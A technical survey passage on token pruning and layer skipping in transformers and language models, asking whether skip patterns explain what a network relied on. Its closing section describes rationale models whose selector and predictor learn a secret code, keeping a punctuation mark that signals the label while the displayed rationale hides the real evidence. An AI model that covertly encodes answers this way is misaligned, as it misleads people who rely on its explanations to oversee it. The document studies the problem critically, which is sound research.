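Ye, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *TR-BERT*, tested the attention score before designing a gate of their own. They ran all tokens through four layers of BERT, sent a selected share on to the later layers and left the others with their fourth-layer states. One way of selecting used attention received. Another used an estimate of how much the loss would change if a token's state at layer 9 were replaced by its state at layer 4:

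$$I = \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{loss}}{\partial H_9}\,(H_9 - H_4)$$

Computing this score requires the correct answer, so a network in use cannot rely on it, but it gives a rough upper limit on how well a score can perform. With only 10% of the tokens selected, it beat the attention score by 9.5 points of accuracy on film reviews and by 31.8 points of overlap with the correct answer on a question-answering dataset. The attention a token receives is evidently a poor guide to which tokens are needed for the answer when few can be kept.

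In TR-BERT, a small two-layer network receives a token's hidden state and computes the probability of selecting the token for further processing. There are two such gates, before the second and the sixth layers. They learn by REINFORCE, with the reward

$$R = \log p(y) - \lambda \cdot (\text{number of selections})$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. For each text, Ye and colleagues sample eight sets of decisions and use the average reward as the baseline.

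This reward keeps rising as the network grows more confident in a correct answer, unlike the reward in Structural-Jump-LSTM. If letting "moving" past a gate raises the probability of "positive" for the film review from 0.93 to 0.96, the first term of the reward rises by 0.032. Selecting "moving" then increases the total reward only if $\lambda$ is below 0.032, so even a perfectly trained gate would drop words that slightly improve the prediction.

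Reinforcement learning works poorly with so many possible patterns. Ye and colleagues therefore fine-tune BERT first, then train only the gates, and finally train everything together. Guan and colleagues leave out this final stage when they criticize TR-BERT for training the gates separately from the rest. While the gates are warming up, 20% of the training steps for question answering and 50% for classification also use selections made with the loss-based score $I$. The gates therefore learn at first partly by imitating an estimate of each token's importance.

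### Training the gate on an explanation

Modarressi, Mohebbi and Pilehvar (2022), in *AdapLeR*, made such imitation the main way of training the gate. Their target is saliency, a standard method for explaining a network's output after the fact:

$$S_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_i^0} \odot h_i^0 \right\rVert_2$$

Here $y_c$ is the network's raw score for class $c$, $h_i^0$ is the vector of token $i$ before the first layer, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. A word has high saliency if small changes to its vector, relative to the vector's size, would change the score a lot.

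The choice of saliency over attention for scoring words followed an experiment on film reviews, in which BERT was fine-tuned on only the highest-scoring words of each review. Accuracy was 92.3% with words chosen by saliency, 78.5% with words chosen by attention and 93.3% with the full reviews. However, the experiment removed words before the first layer, whereas PoWER-BERT removes them after at least one round of attention, so the gap probably overstates how much accuracy PoWER-BERT loses by using attention scores.

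Computing saliencies requires an extra pass through the network, which would take more time than pruning saves. AdapLeR therefore trains small predictors to reproduce the saliencies from the hidden states. The predicted scores in a layer sum to one, and the network drops every token whose score is below $\eta/n$, except the classification token. Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $\eta$ is a learned number of at most 1. In a text of 15 tokens with $\eta = 0.6$, the cutoff is 0.04.

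AdapLeR's skip pattern has a better claim than most to be an explanation, because its gate learned from saliencies, which are themselves explanations. But the saliencies come from versions of BERT that Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned on complete texts. The outputs come from a different network, which they retrained to work with tokens missing. The gate therefore learned an explanation of the first network, and how well it fits the second is an open question. The saliencies also refer to the original words, while a hidden state in the sixth layer contains information from many words.

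Modarressi and colleagues also worried that the penalty on text length could push the predictors to lower a token's score regardless of its real influence. They keep the penalty out of the predictors' own objective and use it to adjust the cutoff. But the penalty also adjusts a factor that multiplies the classification token's share in the saliency targets, so it still affects the scores. If the classification token has a share of 0.1 and the factor is 10, its share rises to 0.53 and every word's share falls by nearly half. The order of the words stays the same, but more of them fall below the cutoff. AdapLeR therefore ranks words by saliency, but which words it drops also depends on how much speed the designers asked for.

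During training, AdapLeR adds a negative number to the attention scores of weak tokens before the softmax, and makes that number more negative after each pass through the data. This gradually reduces the share of attention those tokens receive, which is closer to actually removing them than shrinking their hidden states is.

### Transkimmer

Transkimmer has a gate before each of its twelve layers. Each gate consists of two linear layers with a normalization step and a smooth nonlinear function between them. It takes one token's hidden state and computes the probabilities of keeping and dropping that token. Together, the gates increase the network's number of weights by 7.9% and its computation by 6.5%.

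The gate scores each hidden state separately, so tokens don't compete for a fixed number of places as they do in PoWER-BERT. The first gate comes before any attention, so it receives little more than the word and its position. If "slow" is the fifth word of a review, the first gate has to score it the same whether it is meant as praise or complaint. Later gates receive hidden states that already contain information from other words.

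Guan and colleagues train the gates by Gumbel-softmax with a temperature of 0.1, far below the 0.5 at which Skim-RNN's schedule ends. Ignoring the random noise, a token with a 60% probability of staying gets a mask value of 0.98, so the choice is almost binary from the start. During training, the network keeps dropped tokens but sets the attention weights towards them to zero, so other tokens can't use them. Keeping them allows the gradient to correct the gate if dropping them was a mistake. Guan and colleagues say that the remaining tokens get exactly the values they would get if the dropped tokens were removed. This is true only if the network rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, and their printed formula omits this step. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, zeroing the last leaves 0.5 and 0.3, whereas removing the token would give 0.625 and 0.375.

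The penalty in the objective is the share of tokens kept, averaged over the layers:

$$L' = L + \lambda\,\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{\text{tokens kept at layer } i}{\text{tokens in the text}}$$

The penalty applies to the share of tokens kept across the 12 layers, so the penalty for keeping one token depends on the length of the text. For SST-2, $\lambda$ is 0.3. In a 25-token sentence, keeping one token for one more layer adds $0.3/(12 \times 25) = 0.001$ to the loss, about as much as lowering the probability of the correct label from 0.960 to 0.959. In a 50-token sentence, it adds half as much. Guan and colleagues also choose $\lambda$ separately for each dataset, from 0.1 to 0.8.

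Untrained gates would drop tokens at random, and BERT was not trained to work without them. Guan and colleagues found that this made training unstable, so they start the gates with a bias of about +5 for keeping and −5 for dropping, which puts the initial probability of keeping a token above 99.99%. The penalty then causes all the pruning in the finished network.

The reported average speedup on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, is 10.97x, with less than one point of accuracy lost in nearly all cases. That figure includes the padding that the gates drop, and without padding the speedup is 2.81x.

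### What a token passes on before it leaves

The table shows how the review "slow but funny and moving" passes through a network with three layers, one attention head and PoWER-BERT's rules. The review makes six tokens, including the classification token in front, and the layers keep four, two and one of them in turn. The scores are invented. Each percentage is a token's average share of the attention in that layer, which is its score divided by the number of tokens there.

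| Layer | Attention received | Dropped | What the dropped tokens had passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | classification token 1.3, slow 1.1, but 0.7, funny 1.2, and 0.5, moving 1.2 | but, and | Information about the word itself, to all six tokens (but 12%, and 8%) |
| 2 | classification token 1.2, slow 0.8, funny 1.2, moving 0.8 | slow, moving | The same in layer 1 (slow 18%, moving 20%); then, in layer 2, a mixture of all six tokens (20% each) |
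| 3 | classification token 1.1, funny 0.9 | funny | The same in layers 1 and 2 (20% and 30%); then a further mixture in layer 3 (45%) |

PoWER-BERT removes tokens after a layer's attention step and before its feed-forward step, so "but" takes part in the attention step that gets it dropped. Its low score of 0.7 also measures how much attention the other tokens gave it in that step, which was 12%. The classification token and "slow" may both carry some information from "but" from then on, and "slow" passes on its own mixture in the second layer. By the end, the skip pattern shows all five words as dropped, though each has had at least one chance to affect the label.

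The same entry in a skip pattern can mean different things in different designs. If Transkimmer's first gate drops "but", the word has passed no information to other tokens. TR-BERT has no gate before the first layer, so every token gets at least one round of attention, and a token dropped at the second gate has had five rounds. AdapLeR must sometimes drop tokens before the first layer, because it reaches a 22-fold speedup on one dataset, and the speedup could not exceed 12-fold if every token went through the first of twelve equal layers.

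PoWER-BERT, Learned Token Pruning and AdapLeR discard a dropped token's hidden state. TR-BERT and Transkimmer forward it, copying the state from the layer where the token stopped straight to the final output. This makes no difference when classifying a film review if the label comes only from the classification token. In question answering, the network finds the answer inside a text by scoring every token's final state as a possible beginning or end. With forwarding, even a token dropped before the second layer can be part of the answer. Modarressi and colleagues leave such tasks to future work because AdapLeR discards the states these tasks require.

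| Design | What decides | How it learns | Dropped token |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoWER-BERT | Attention received, fixed number kept per layer | Soft multipliers, then retraining with removal | Discarded |
| Learned Token Pruning | Attention received, threshold per layer | Soft mask, then retraining with removal | Discarded |
| TR-BERT | Two-layer network on the hidden state, at two points | REINFORCE with some imitation | Forwarded |
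| AdapLeR | Predicted saliency, cutoff per layer | Imitation of saliencies, gradually stronger mask | Discarded |
| Transkimmer | Two-layer network on the hidden state, before every layer | Gumbel-softmax and a penalty on the share kept | Forwarded |

### Images and newer gates

Montello and colleagues review 31 papers on dropping or merging tokens in vision transformers, where each token is a patch of the image. *Learned Thresholds Token Merging and Pruning for Vision Transformers* (2023) both drops and merges tokens, using learned thresholds much like those of Kim and colleagues. Merging combines several tokens into one, so a patch can lose its own token while some of its content stays in the network.

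Recent gates consider more than a single hidden state. *DORA* (2026), which returns to reinforcement learning, divides the decision into stages. A gate first uses the classification token's key to decide whether to prune at this layer. A controller then sets the number of patches to remove, and a selector scores the patches using that number as one input. Before the scoring, a small transformer layer relates the remaining patches to each other. A patch's score can therefore depend on which others remain and how many will be removed. One patch may rank above another under light pruning and below it under heavy pruning, so the gate's skip patterns don't reflect a single order of importance.

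*SheafPrune* (2026) describes a token selector for models that answer questions about images. The selector receives the share of tokens to keep, along with the question and the earlier dialogue, so the same image can produce a different skip pattern for each question. It is not given the correct answer during training, because a selector that relied on the answer would not work in use.

Patel, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *TokenGate*, changed what the score does after the choice. TokenGate adds one gate to an existing language model, at a chosen layer. A small network computes a score $b_j$ for each token, and the $K$ highest-scoring ones go on, along with any tokens that the user protects, such as the question. The later layers then use the score again in their attention weights, which in simplified form are

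$$a_{ij} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \gamma\, b_j\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number that each attention head learns. This gives the gate a gradient from the ordinary task loss, so Patel and colleagues need neither a soft mask nor a skip penalty, and the network trains with real removal from the beginning. A list of kept and dropped tokens leaves out part of what this gate does, however. With $\gamma = 1$, a kept token that scores 1.5 gets 2.7 times the attention of one that scores 0.5, other things being equal, in every layer after the gate.

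Patel and colleagues also report that one trained model works with different values of $K$, but say that designs with a penalty need retraining for each budget. Some thresholds can still be adjusted after training. In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) set such thresholds with a statistical test on separate examples, which keeps the expected loss of accuracy below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. The limit applies to the average over many texts, so dropping a token can still change the output for any single text.

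## How language models learn to pass over context and layers

A classifier produces one label for a film review, so its gates only need to keep the tokens that help predict that label. A language model generates text one token at a time, computing each token from the text before it. A word that was useless for the first twenty tokens may therefore be essential for the twenty-first.

Each token in such a model can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. The model stores each layer's keys and values in a key-value cache. For a long text, the cache takes up a lot of memory, and the attention step takes a long time to process it.

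Suppose a user pastes in the film review and asks, "When did they see it?" The answer requires "Friday", and the model may have skipped that word in three ways. It may have erased "Friday" from a layer's cache, so no later token can read the word there. It may have kept "Friday" in the cache without reading it, so the token that produces the answer can still read it. Or "Friday" may have bypassed a layer, so its hidden state reached the next layer unchanged and later layers can still use it.

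### Removing a token from memory

Anagnostidis, Pavllo and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Context Pruning for Efficient and Interpretable Autoregressive Transformers*, fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to delete tokens from its own cache. They gave each layer two extra matrices, which turn a token's hidden state into an "interaction" query and key. These are vectors of 64 numbers that serve only to decide on removal. When a new token $n$ arrives, the layer compares its interaction query with the interaction key of each earlier token $j$:

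$$\bar{I}_{n,j} = \sigma\left(\frac{q_n \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{r}} + \beta\right)$$

Here $r$ is 64 and $\beta$ is a number that the layer learns. In the finished model, $\sigma$ is a step function, which gives 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. Whether token $k$ can read token $j$ depends on all the comparisons up to that point:

$$I_{k,j} = \prod_{n=j+1}^{k} \bar{I}_{n,j}$$

A single 0 makes the product zero permanently, so "Friday" stays readable only as long as every token after it has produced a 1. The layer adds $\log I_{k,j}$ to the attention scores before the softmax, which gives a removed token a weight of zero in all heads. The starting value of $\beta$ is 2, which favours keeping tokens, but Anagnostidis and colleagues report that the model still drops many at the start of training.

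A step function would block the gradient, so $\sigma$ starts as a smooth curve and grows steeper over 25,000 training steps. While the curve is smooth, a token fades gradually. If three later tokens produce 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the token's attention weight is multiplied by their product, 0.36, and the layer then rescales all the weights to sum to one.

The skip penalty is $\gamma$ times the average of $I_{k,j}$ over all pairs of tokens and all layers, so it rewards early removal. In a text of 1,000 tokens, removing the 100th token immediately takes 900 terms out of a layer's sum, while waiting until the 900th token takes out only 101. But soon after a token appears, the model has little information about whether the rest of the text will make it relevant. If the user's question comes after the review, the layer may remove "Friday" before the model reads the question. Such a removal reflects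 what was usually safe to drop in the Wikipedia articles and books used for training.

Each removal applies to only one layer, so "Friday" may be gone from the cache of layer 5 but still be in the cache of layer 6. Anagnostidis and colleagues also tried a version in which a token removed at one layer was removed from all later ones, as in most of the pruned classifiers, but it worked less well. They found that the middle layers could often work with fewer tokens than the last ones, which isn't possible when removals carry over.

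Anagnostidis and colleagues present the method as an aid to interpretability that gives "valuable insight into the model's decision-making process". Their evidence is that the skip patterns look sensible. Most removals happen when the model processes a punctuation mark, which they explain by saying that details within a sentence matter less once it is over. They also note that layers differ and that understanding this will take more research. Separately, they joined three unrelated paragraphs, about Lebanon, motorcycles and a Greek dance tune, and found that the later paragraphs had lost access to most of the earlier ones, especially in layers 7 to 10.

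The demonstration is the better evidence of the two, because anyone can tell in advance that a paragraph on motorcycles does not need one on Lebanon. But it uses a single constructed text, and like the other observations it shows only where the network cuts off access. Nobody put a removed token back to see whether the output changed. One caption calls removed tokens irrelevant for every later step, which is true in the sense that the layer can no longer use them. The same would be true of a token that the layer removed by mistake.

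The skip pattern is also specific to the fine-tuned model and can't be attributed to the original GPT-2. When Anagnostidis and colleagues trained only the new matrices and left the rest of GPT-2 unchanged, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by 9.3 on average at the same level of pruning. So in the full method, the rest of the network must have learned to work without the dropped tokens.

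### Leaving a token unread

The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a design that erases nothing. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes this design, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the company added by further training to a model that had until then read the whole text at every step. A small component called an indexer scores every earlier token $s$ for the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{H} w_{t,j} \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

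The indexer has $H$ heads and computes its own queries and keys. For each earlier token, ReLU replaces negative dot products with zero, and the indexer sums the results using weights $w_{t,j}$ that come from the current token. With two heads weighted 1.0 and 0.5, a token with dot products of 2.0 and −3.0 scores 2.0, and a token with 0.5 and 1.0 scores 1.0.

The layer then selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and all its attention heads read only those. *IndexCache* (2026) describes how each layer scores all the earlier tokens again and makes its own selection. Each layer also repeats this process for every new token the model generates, so a token it has repeatedly skipped can still be selected later.

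The selection covers 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. It covers all of a text with fewer than 2,048 tokens, so the film review on its own would have no skip pattern. *StreamIndex* (2026) points out that, for a given query, a token's score does not depend on the other tokens. But selection depends on how the token ranks among them, so if the user pastes a long report between the review and the question, "Friday" could get the same score as before and still drop out of the selection.

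The indexer learns by imitating the model's main attention. In a warm-up phase of 1,000 steps, the model still reads everything and only the indexer learns. For each token $t$, DeepSeek adds up the attention weights of all heads and scales the totals so that they sum to one. This gives a target distribution $p_t$ over the earlier tokens, and the indexer's loss is

$$L^I = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t \,\|\, \mathrm{Softmax}(I_t)\big)$$

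where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. After the warm-up, the layers read only the selected tokens, and the whole model trains for another 15,000 steps on about 944 billion tokens. The main model now learns from its errors in predicting the next token. The indexer still learns only from $L^I$, which from this point on compares the two distributions over the selected tokens alone.

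The indexer therefore receives no direct signal about whether its selection helps the model predict. The model skips the tokens that the indexer predicts will get little attention. Ye and colleagues found that attention was a poor guide to which tokens BERT needed when only a few could be kept. A large language model that keeps 2,048 tokens is a very different case, but nothing in the indexer's training rules out the same weakness.

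Summing attention across heads also favours tokens that get a little attention from every head. Suppose that in a layer with four heads, "but" gets 90% of one head's attention and none from the others, for a total of 0.9. If "film" gets the remaining 10% from that head and 30% from each of the other three, its total is 1.0, and the target ranks it higher even if only the first head matters for the output. In the long second phase, the loss for each query includes only the tokens that the indexer selected. If the indexer wrongly skips "but", the loss contains no term that would raise the score of "but" for that query.

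### Selection in DeepSeek's models of 2026

In DeepSeek's newer models, the indexer selects compressed cache entries instead of individual tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models for texts of up to a million tokens, in which some layers merge neighbouring tokens into one entry by a learned weighted average before the indexer makes its selection. *StreamIndex* reports one entry for every four tokens, and 512 or 1,024 selected entries per query. Neighbouring entries overlap, so each is an average over eight tokens. If each word and punctuation mark in the review is one token, "Friday", the colon, "slow" and "at" fall into the same group of four. The skip pattern can then show that a layer read this entry, but not whether the day or the criticism led to its selection.

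The other layers that cover the whole text compress it much further and read all of the resulting entries. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that V4-Flash, the smaller of the two models, has 21 layers with an indexer and 20 layers that merge every 128 tokens into one entry. For a text of a million tokens, an indexed layer reads 512 of about 250,000 entries, while a heavily compressed layer reads all of its roughly 7,800. Both kinds also read a window of the most recent tokens in uncompressed form. Whether a token goes unread therefore depends on the layer. A token that all 21 indexers skip still enters the other 20 layers as part of a coarse average.

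*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), on a model that DeepSeek released in September, reduces the cost of selection by sharing it. The model has 40 layers. Two of them read only recent tokens, and the designers assigned each of the others one of three roles:

- A layer in "full" mode computes its own cache entries and selects 512 of them.
- A layer in "reindex" mode takes over the entries of an earlier layer but makes its own selection.
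- A layer in "reuse" mode takes over both the entries and the selection.

In the upper half of the network, the first layer in full mode also selects a pool of candidate positions (16,384 in the report's example), and the later layers can select only from that pool.

Layer 30 may thus skip an entry because of a score computed in another layer, and the skip pattern doesn't show whether layer 30's own score would have led it to read that entry. DeepSeek evidently expects that it sometimes would, since it reports that sharing one selection across a whole network limits performance.

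The model also contains a large skip that it did not learn. Most tokens in the user's prompt go through only the lower 20 layers, without a gate selecting them, and the upper layers derive their long-range keys and values for these tokens from the output of layer 20. The token "Friday" skipped the upper half of the network only because it was in the prompt and not close to the end.

The software that runs a model can change which entries the model skips. *AttentionIndex* (2026) evaluates faster ways of finding the highest-scoring entries by measuring how much of the indexer's exact selection they recover. When they recover less than all of it, the same model with the same weights skips different entries depending on how its operator runs it.

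### Bypassing a layer

In the designs so far, every new token goes through the layers in the normal way and the savings come from what it reads. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, save computation on the token itself. In some layers, a router multiplies the hidden state $x_i$ of each token by a learned vector, which gives a single number $r_i$. The $k$ tokens with the highest numbers go through the layer and the rest go around it:

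$$x_i' = \begin{cases} r_i\, f_i(\tilde{X}) + x_i & \text{if token } i \text{ is in the top } k \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the attention and feed-forward steps together, and $\tilde{X}$ is the set of selected tokens. Multiplying the layer's result by $r_i$ gives the router a gradient from the ordinary loss, much as reusing the score does in TokenGate. There is no skip penalty, because the designer fixes the amount of computation by choosing $k$.

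In the best version, every second layer processed all 2,048 tokens, and each of the other layers had a router that selected 256 of them to process. Models that selected tokens at random, rather than learning which to select, performed far worse.

When "Friday" bypasses a layer in a language model, the model does less computation to predict the next token, because it computes that prediction from the hidden state at "Friday". Later tokens also can't attend to "Friday" in that layer, because attention there runs only among the selected tokens. They can attend to it again in the next ordinary layer, using the hidden state it had before the bypass.

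Raposo and colleagues point out that the router has to balance a token's effect on the next prediction with its usefulness to later tokens. A token may skip a layer because the next token is easy to predict, or because later tokens have no use for it there. It may go through the layer because the next token is hard to predict, even if the token itself contributes little to the rest of the text. The skip pattern doesn't show which reason applied, so it is a weaker guide to what a model relied on than the pattern of a pruned classifier, whose tokens matter only for the one label. Raposo and colleagues suggest routing queries, keys and values separately in future models, which would at least separate the two reasons.

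Choosing the top $k$ tokens raises another problem, because each token is compared with later ones. Suppose a layer can process only three words of the review, and "slow" has the third-highest score among the first eight words. The later words "superbly", "acted" and "funny" score higher, so the layer skips "slow". The model can make this comparison in training, when the whole text is available, but in use it has to decide about "slow" before it has generated the later words. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as information leakage. Whether "slow" goes through the layer depends on words the model is supposed to predict, so during training the choice could give some of them away, which is a form of encoding.

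Raposo and colleagues tested two solutions. The first adds a loss that pushes the router's output above 0.5 for tokens in the top $k$ and below 0.5 for the others, so that the model can later decide about each token separately. This loss changes the main training objective by 0.2 to 0.3%. The second trains a small separate network to predict from a token's hidden state whether the token will be in the top $k$, and does not affect the main objective.

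The predictions soon reached an accuracy of 97% or more, but always predicting a bypass would already be right 87.5% of the time. At 97%, about 61 of 2,048 decisions differ from the true top $k$, which contains only 256 tokens. The model performs almost as well with the predicted choices, but the skip pattern it then uses only approximates the one it trained with.

In Mixture-of-Recursions, designed by Bae and colleagues, tokens can pass through a single block of layers several times, and a router sets the number of passes for each token. In one version, the router selects the highest-scoring tokens before each pass. With three passes, all tokens go through the first, two thirds through the second and one third through the third. A token that drops out can't return, whereas in Mixture-of-Depths a token can skip a middle layer and still go through a later one. In the other version, the router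 sets each token's number of passes at the start, using only that token's hidden state. Later tokens then can't affect the choice, but training needs an extra mechanism to keep the router from sending too many tokens to the same depth.

Bae and colleagues also compare two kinds of cache, which differ in whether other tokens can still attend to a token after it exits early. If each pass has its own cache, a token that stops after the first pass leaves no keys or values for the second, so tokens still active there can't attend to it. If all passes share the keys and values from the first pass, active tokens can attend to it in every pass, but only in its first-pass form. Two models could therefore have the same skip pattern for "Friday" even though only one of them can still attend to the word in its third pass.

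*vSkipper* (2026) is a system for running layer-skipping models, such as FlexiDepth, on the software that companies use to serve many users at once. It preserves the cache of every layer, so a token that skips a layer can remain visible to later tokens there. *VALSE* (2026) uses the first few layers to estimate how difficult an input is, then chooses which layers to run for all of its tokens. Because every token in the input skips the same layers, the skip pattern contains no information about individual words.

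### One answer, many skip patterns

The table lists what each design skips and which outputs the skip affects directly.

| Design | What decides | What it skips | Where | Outputs directly affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Context Pruning | Any later token, by its interaction query | An earlier token's key and value | One layer's cache | All from the removal onwards |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention (V3.2) | Indexer, for the current token | All but 2,048 earlier tokens | Every layer, with separate selections | The one computed at the current token |
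| DeepSeek-V4 | Indexer, for the current token | All but 512 or 1,024 compressed entries | Layers with an indexer | The one computed at the current token |
| Mixture-of-Depths | Router, from the token's hidden state | The whole layer, for that token | Every second layer, with separate choices | The token's own prediction, and later ones that could have read it there |
| Mixture-of-Recursions | Router, from the token's hidden state | All remaining passes, for that token | From the exit onwards | The token's own prediction and, with separate caches, later ones |

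A pruned classifier has one skip pattern per text, whereas a generating model with an indexer has one for each new token at each indexed layer. When V4-Flash writes a 200-token answer, its 21 indexers make 4,200 selections, in addition to those made for every prompt token. That is too many to inspect individually, so one might average them and colour each word by how often the model read it.

The next table uses an imaginary model, with two layers that select individual words, to show what such a picture would hide. The user asks whether the film was any good and when the couple saw it, and the model answers "Good. Friday."

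| Word in the review | "Good", layer 1 | "Good", layer 2 | "Friday", layer 1 | "Friday", layer 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | unread | unread | read | read | 50% |
| superbly | read | read | unread | unread | 50% |
| slow | read | unread | read | unread | 50% |
| but | unread | read | unread | read | 50% |

All four words would have the same colour, even though the model read "Friday" only when it produced the day and "superbly" only when it produced the verdict. Someone using the average to explain why the model called the film good could wrongly conclude that the day mattered as much as the praise. The picture also doesn't show that no layer read "slow" and "but" together, so no attention step could combine the criticism directly with the word that qualifies it.

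Averaging over a realistic number of selections can almost hide a crucial word. If only one of the 4,200 selections includes "Friday", the word's average is 0.02%, even though that one reading may have supplied the day in the output. A word that the model reads constantly for grammar would have a much higher average.

The meaning of an average also depends on the architecture. In Mixture-of-Depths, every second layer processes all tokens, so even a token that skips every routed layer passes through half the layers. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, some layers reuse another layer's selection, so an average over layers counts that selection several times and can make one layer's choice look like agreement among many.

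Dynamic Context Pruning allows a more compact record without averaging. A removed token never comes back, so the record needs only one number per token and layer, the position at which that layer removed the token. For a 1,000-token text in the smallest GPT-2, which has twelve layers, these 12,000 numbers determine exactly which tokens each layer could read at every step. DeepSeek's selections cannot be shortened this way, because the model may read a token for one output after skipping it for the previous one.

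## How a skipped token can still affect the output

A skip pattern lists the tokens a network left out, but a token can leave traces elsewhere before the network drops it. To see where to look for them, write the output as

$$\text{output} = g(m, k, r)$$

Here $m$ is the skip pattern, $k$ is what the later computation receives from the kept tokens, and $r$ is any information the network retains from the skipped tokens. If a network skips "slow" in the film review, we can be certain the word had no influence on the output if replacing it with any other word would have left $m$, $k$ and $r$ unchanged. Few designs guarantee that all three would stay the same.

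### Routes from a skipped token to the output

The skip pattern $m$ depends on a token if the gate receives that token before deciding whether to skip it. Skim-RNN, the skip agent of Structural-Jump-LSTM and nearly all gates in transformers work this way, while LSTM-Jump and Skip RNN select which tokens to skip before receiving them. In Structural-Jump-LSTM, a skip can also affect the next decision, because the skip agent receives its own last action as an input. Its decision about "at" can therefore depend on its having just skipped "slow", even though the LSTM's state contains no information about that word.

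In a transformer, a skipped token can also affect $k$, because the kept tokens may have attended to it in earlier layers. Only a gate before the first layer, such as Transkimmer's first gate, prevents this. In a language model, the influence may pass through several tokens. Suppose a model with an indexer answers "When did they see it?", and the token that produces the answer does not select "Friday" in any layer. The colon after "Friday" may have attended to the word in layer 3, the question mark to the colon in layer 10, and the answering token to the question mark in layer 20. To rule this out, one would have to trace which tokens every token attended to in each layer, and show that no chain leads from "Friday" to the answer. The answering token's skip pattern shows only which tokens it attended to directly.

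The remainder $r$ is empty in designs that discard the states of dropped tokens, but not in TR-BERT and Transkimmer, which forward those states to the output. Guan and colleagues point out that forwarding also suits named entity recognition, in which the network marks the names of people, places and organizations. A name that Transkimmer drops before the fifth layer still gets a label, based on its state at that point, so its early exit shows only that the network labeled it without processing it in further layers.

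In Skim-RNN, a skimmed word can affect the output in a different way, because it updates part of the hidden state. An LSTM also has a second vector, its memory, and Seo and colleagues apply the partial update to both. If each vector has 100 numbers and $d' = 10$ of them are updated, a skimmed word changes 20 numbers out of 200. The next full update takes the whole state as input, so the change can spread to all 200. One of their networks skimmed 90.7% of the words in film reviews that averaged 282 words, or about 256 partial updates and 26 full ones per review. A skimmed word is certain to leave the state unchanged only if $d'$ is zero, which turns skimming into skipping.

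The number of skipped words alone can affect the output, because adding a word to a skipped passage can change where the network resumes reading. In Structural-Jump-LSTM, the length of a jump can also carry information about the punctuation in the skipped passage. In LSTM-Jump and Skip RNN, it can carry information about the words already processed.

AdapLeR shows a similar effect without jumping. A word that the network drops can keep another word in, because the cutoff $\eta/n$ depends on the number of tokens $n$. In a text of ten tokens with $\eta = 0.6$, the cutoff is 0.060. Suppose the network keeps "funny", which scores 0.062, and drops "at", which scores 0.010. If the writer had left out "at" and the other words had kept their relative scores, "funny" would score 0.0626. But the cutoff for nine tokens is 0.0667, so the network would now drop "funny" too.

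| Route | Open in | Closed in |
|---|---|---|
| The gate receives the token before skipping it | Skim-RNN, Structural-Jump-LSTM's skip agent, pruned transformers | LSTM-Jump, Skip RNN |
| Other tokens draw on it first | Pruned transformers, language models with an indexer | Transkimmer's first gate, recurrent networks with one layer |
| The network forwards its state | TR-BERT, Transkimmer, Mixture-of-Depths | PoWER-BERT, Learned Token Pruning, AdapLeR |
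| It changes part of the hidden state | Skim-RNN | LSTM-Jump, Skip RNN, Structural-Jump-LSTM |
| Its presence changes a length or a count | Jumping networks, AdapLeR | Skim-RNN with $d' = 0$ and one layer |

### Skipping once the answer is settled

A network may also skip a word that bears directly on its classification, because earlier words have already settled it. Suppose "moving" is three times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, whatever else the review says. If the network gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 before reading "moving", the word raises that probability to 0.75. If earlier praise has brought the probability to 0.97, the word raises it only to 0.99.

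The word "moving" adds 0.405 to the logarithmic term in TR-BERT's reward when the network's prediction is undecided, but only 0.020 when the prediction is nearly certain. With a penalty of 0.1 per selected token, a perfectly trained gate would keep the word in the first review and skip it in the second, even though it is equally strong evidence in both.

This kind of skip reflects how certain the network was, and that certainty may be misplaced. Given "Superbly acted, but the plot is a mess", LSTM-Jump can read the first two words, draw a jump size of 0 and stop. Someone who took the skip pattern as an explanation might conclude that the network treated the plot as irrelevant, when it had stopped before reading about it.

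### When the choice of words is a code

Encoding also begins with a gate that processes more tokens than it keeps, but here the choice of tokens conveys the answer. Researchers have mostly studied encoding in models that extract rationales. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced an influential design for these models, and *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) analyses that design and proposes a fix.

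In this design, a selector processes the whole text and assigns each word a 1 or a 0, and a predictor produces the label from only the words marked 1. Both are trained to make the predictor accurate, with penalties that limit how many words the selector keeps and how many separate pieces they form. The training data doesn't mark which words to keep. This arrangement is called cooperative rationalization because both components are trained toward the same goal.

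The shared goal also rewards a secret code. Take two short reviews:

> Well shot, but not good.
>
> Well shot, and very good.

The selector reads "not good" in a negative review and "very good" in a positive one. It keeps only a comma from the negative review and only a full stop from the positive one. During training, the predictor learns to label a comma "negative" and a full stop "positive", so it labels both reviews correctly. Both reviews contain both marks, so neither mark's presence in a review indicates its sentiment. The labels depend on "not good" and "very good", which the skip pattern shows as skipped.

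The sufficiency score doesn't detect this code. The system is designed so that its output on the full review is the predictor's output on the comma, so giving the predictor only the comma changes nothing and the score is zero, the best possible score. Limiting the rationale's length doesn't help either, because one punctuation mark is as short as a rationale can be.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* calls such solutions degenerate and gives an even simpler one, in which the selector keeps the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. The predictor can then determine the label from the kept word's position alone.

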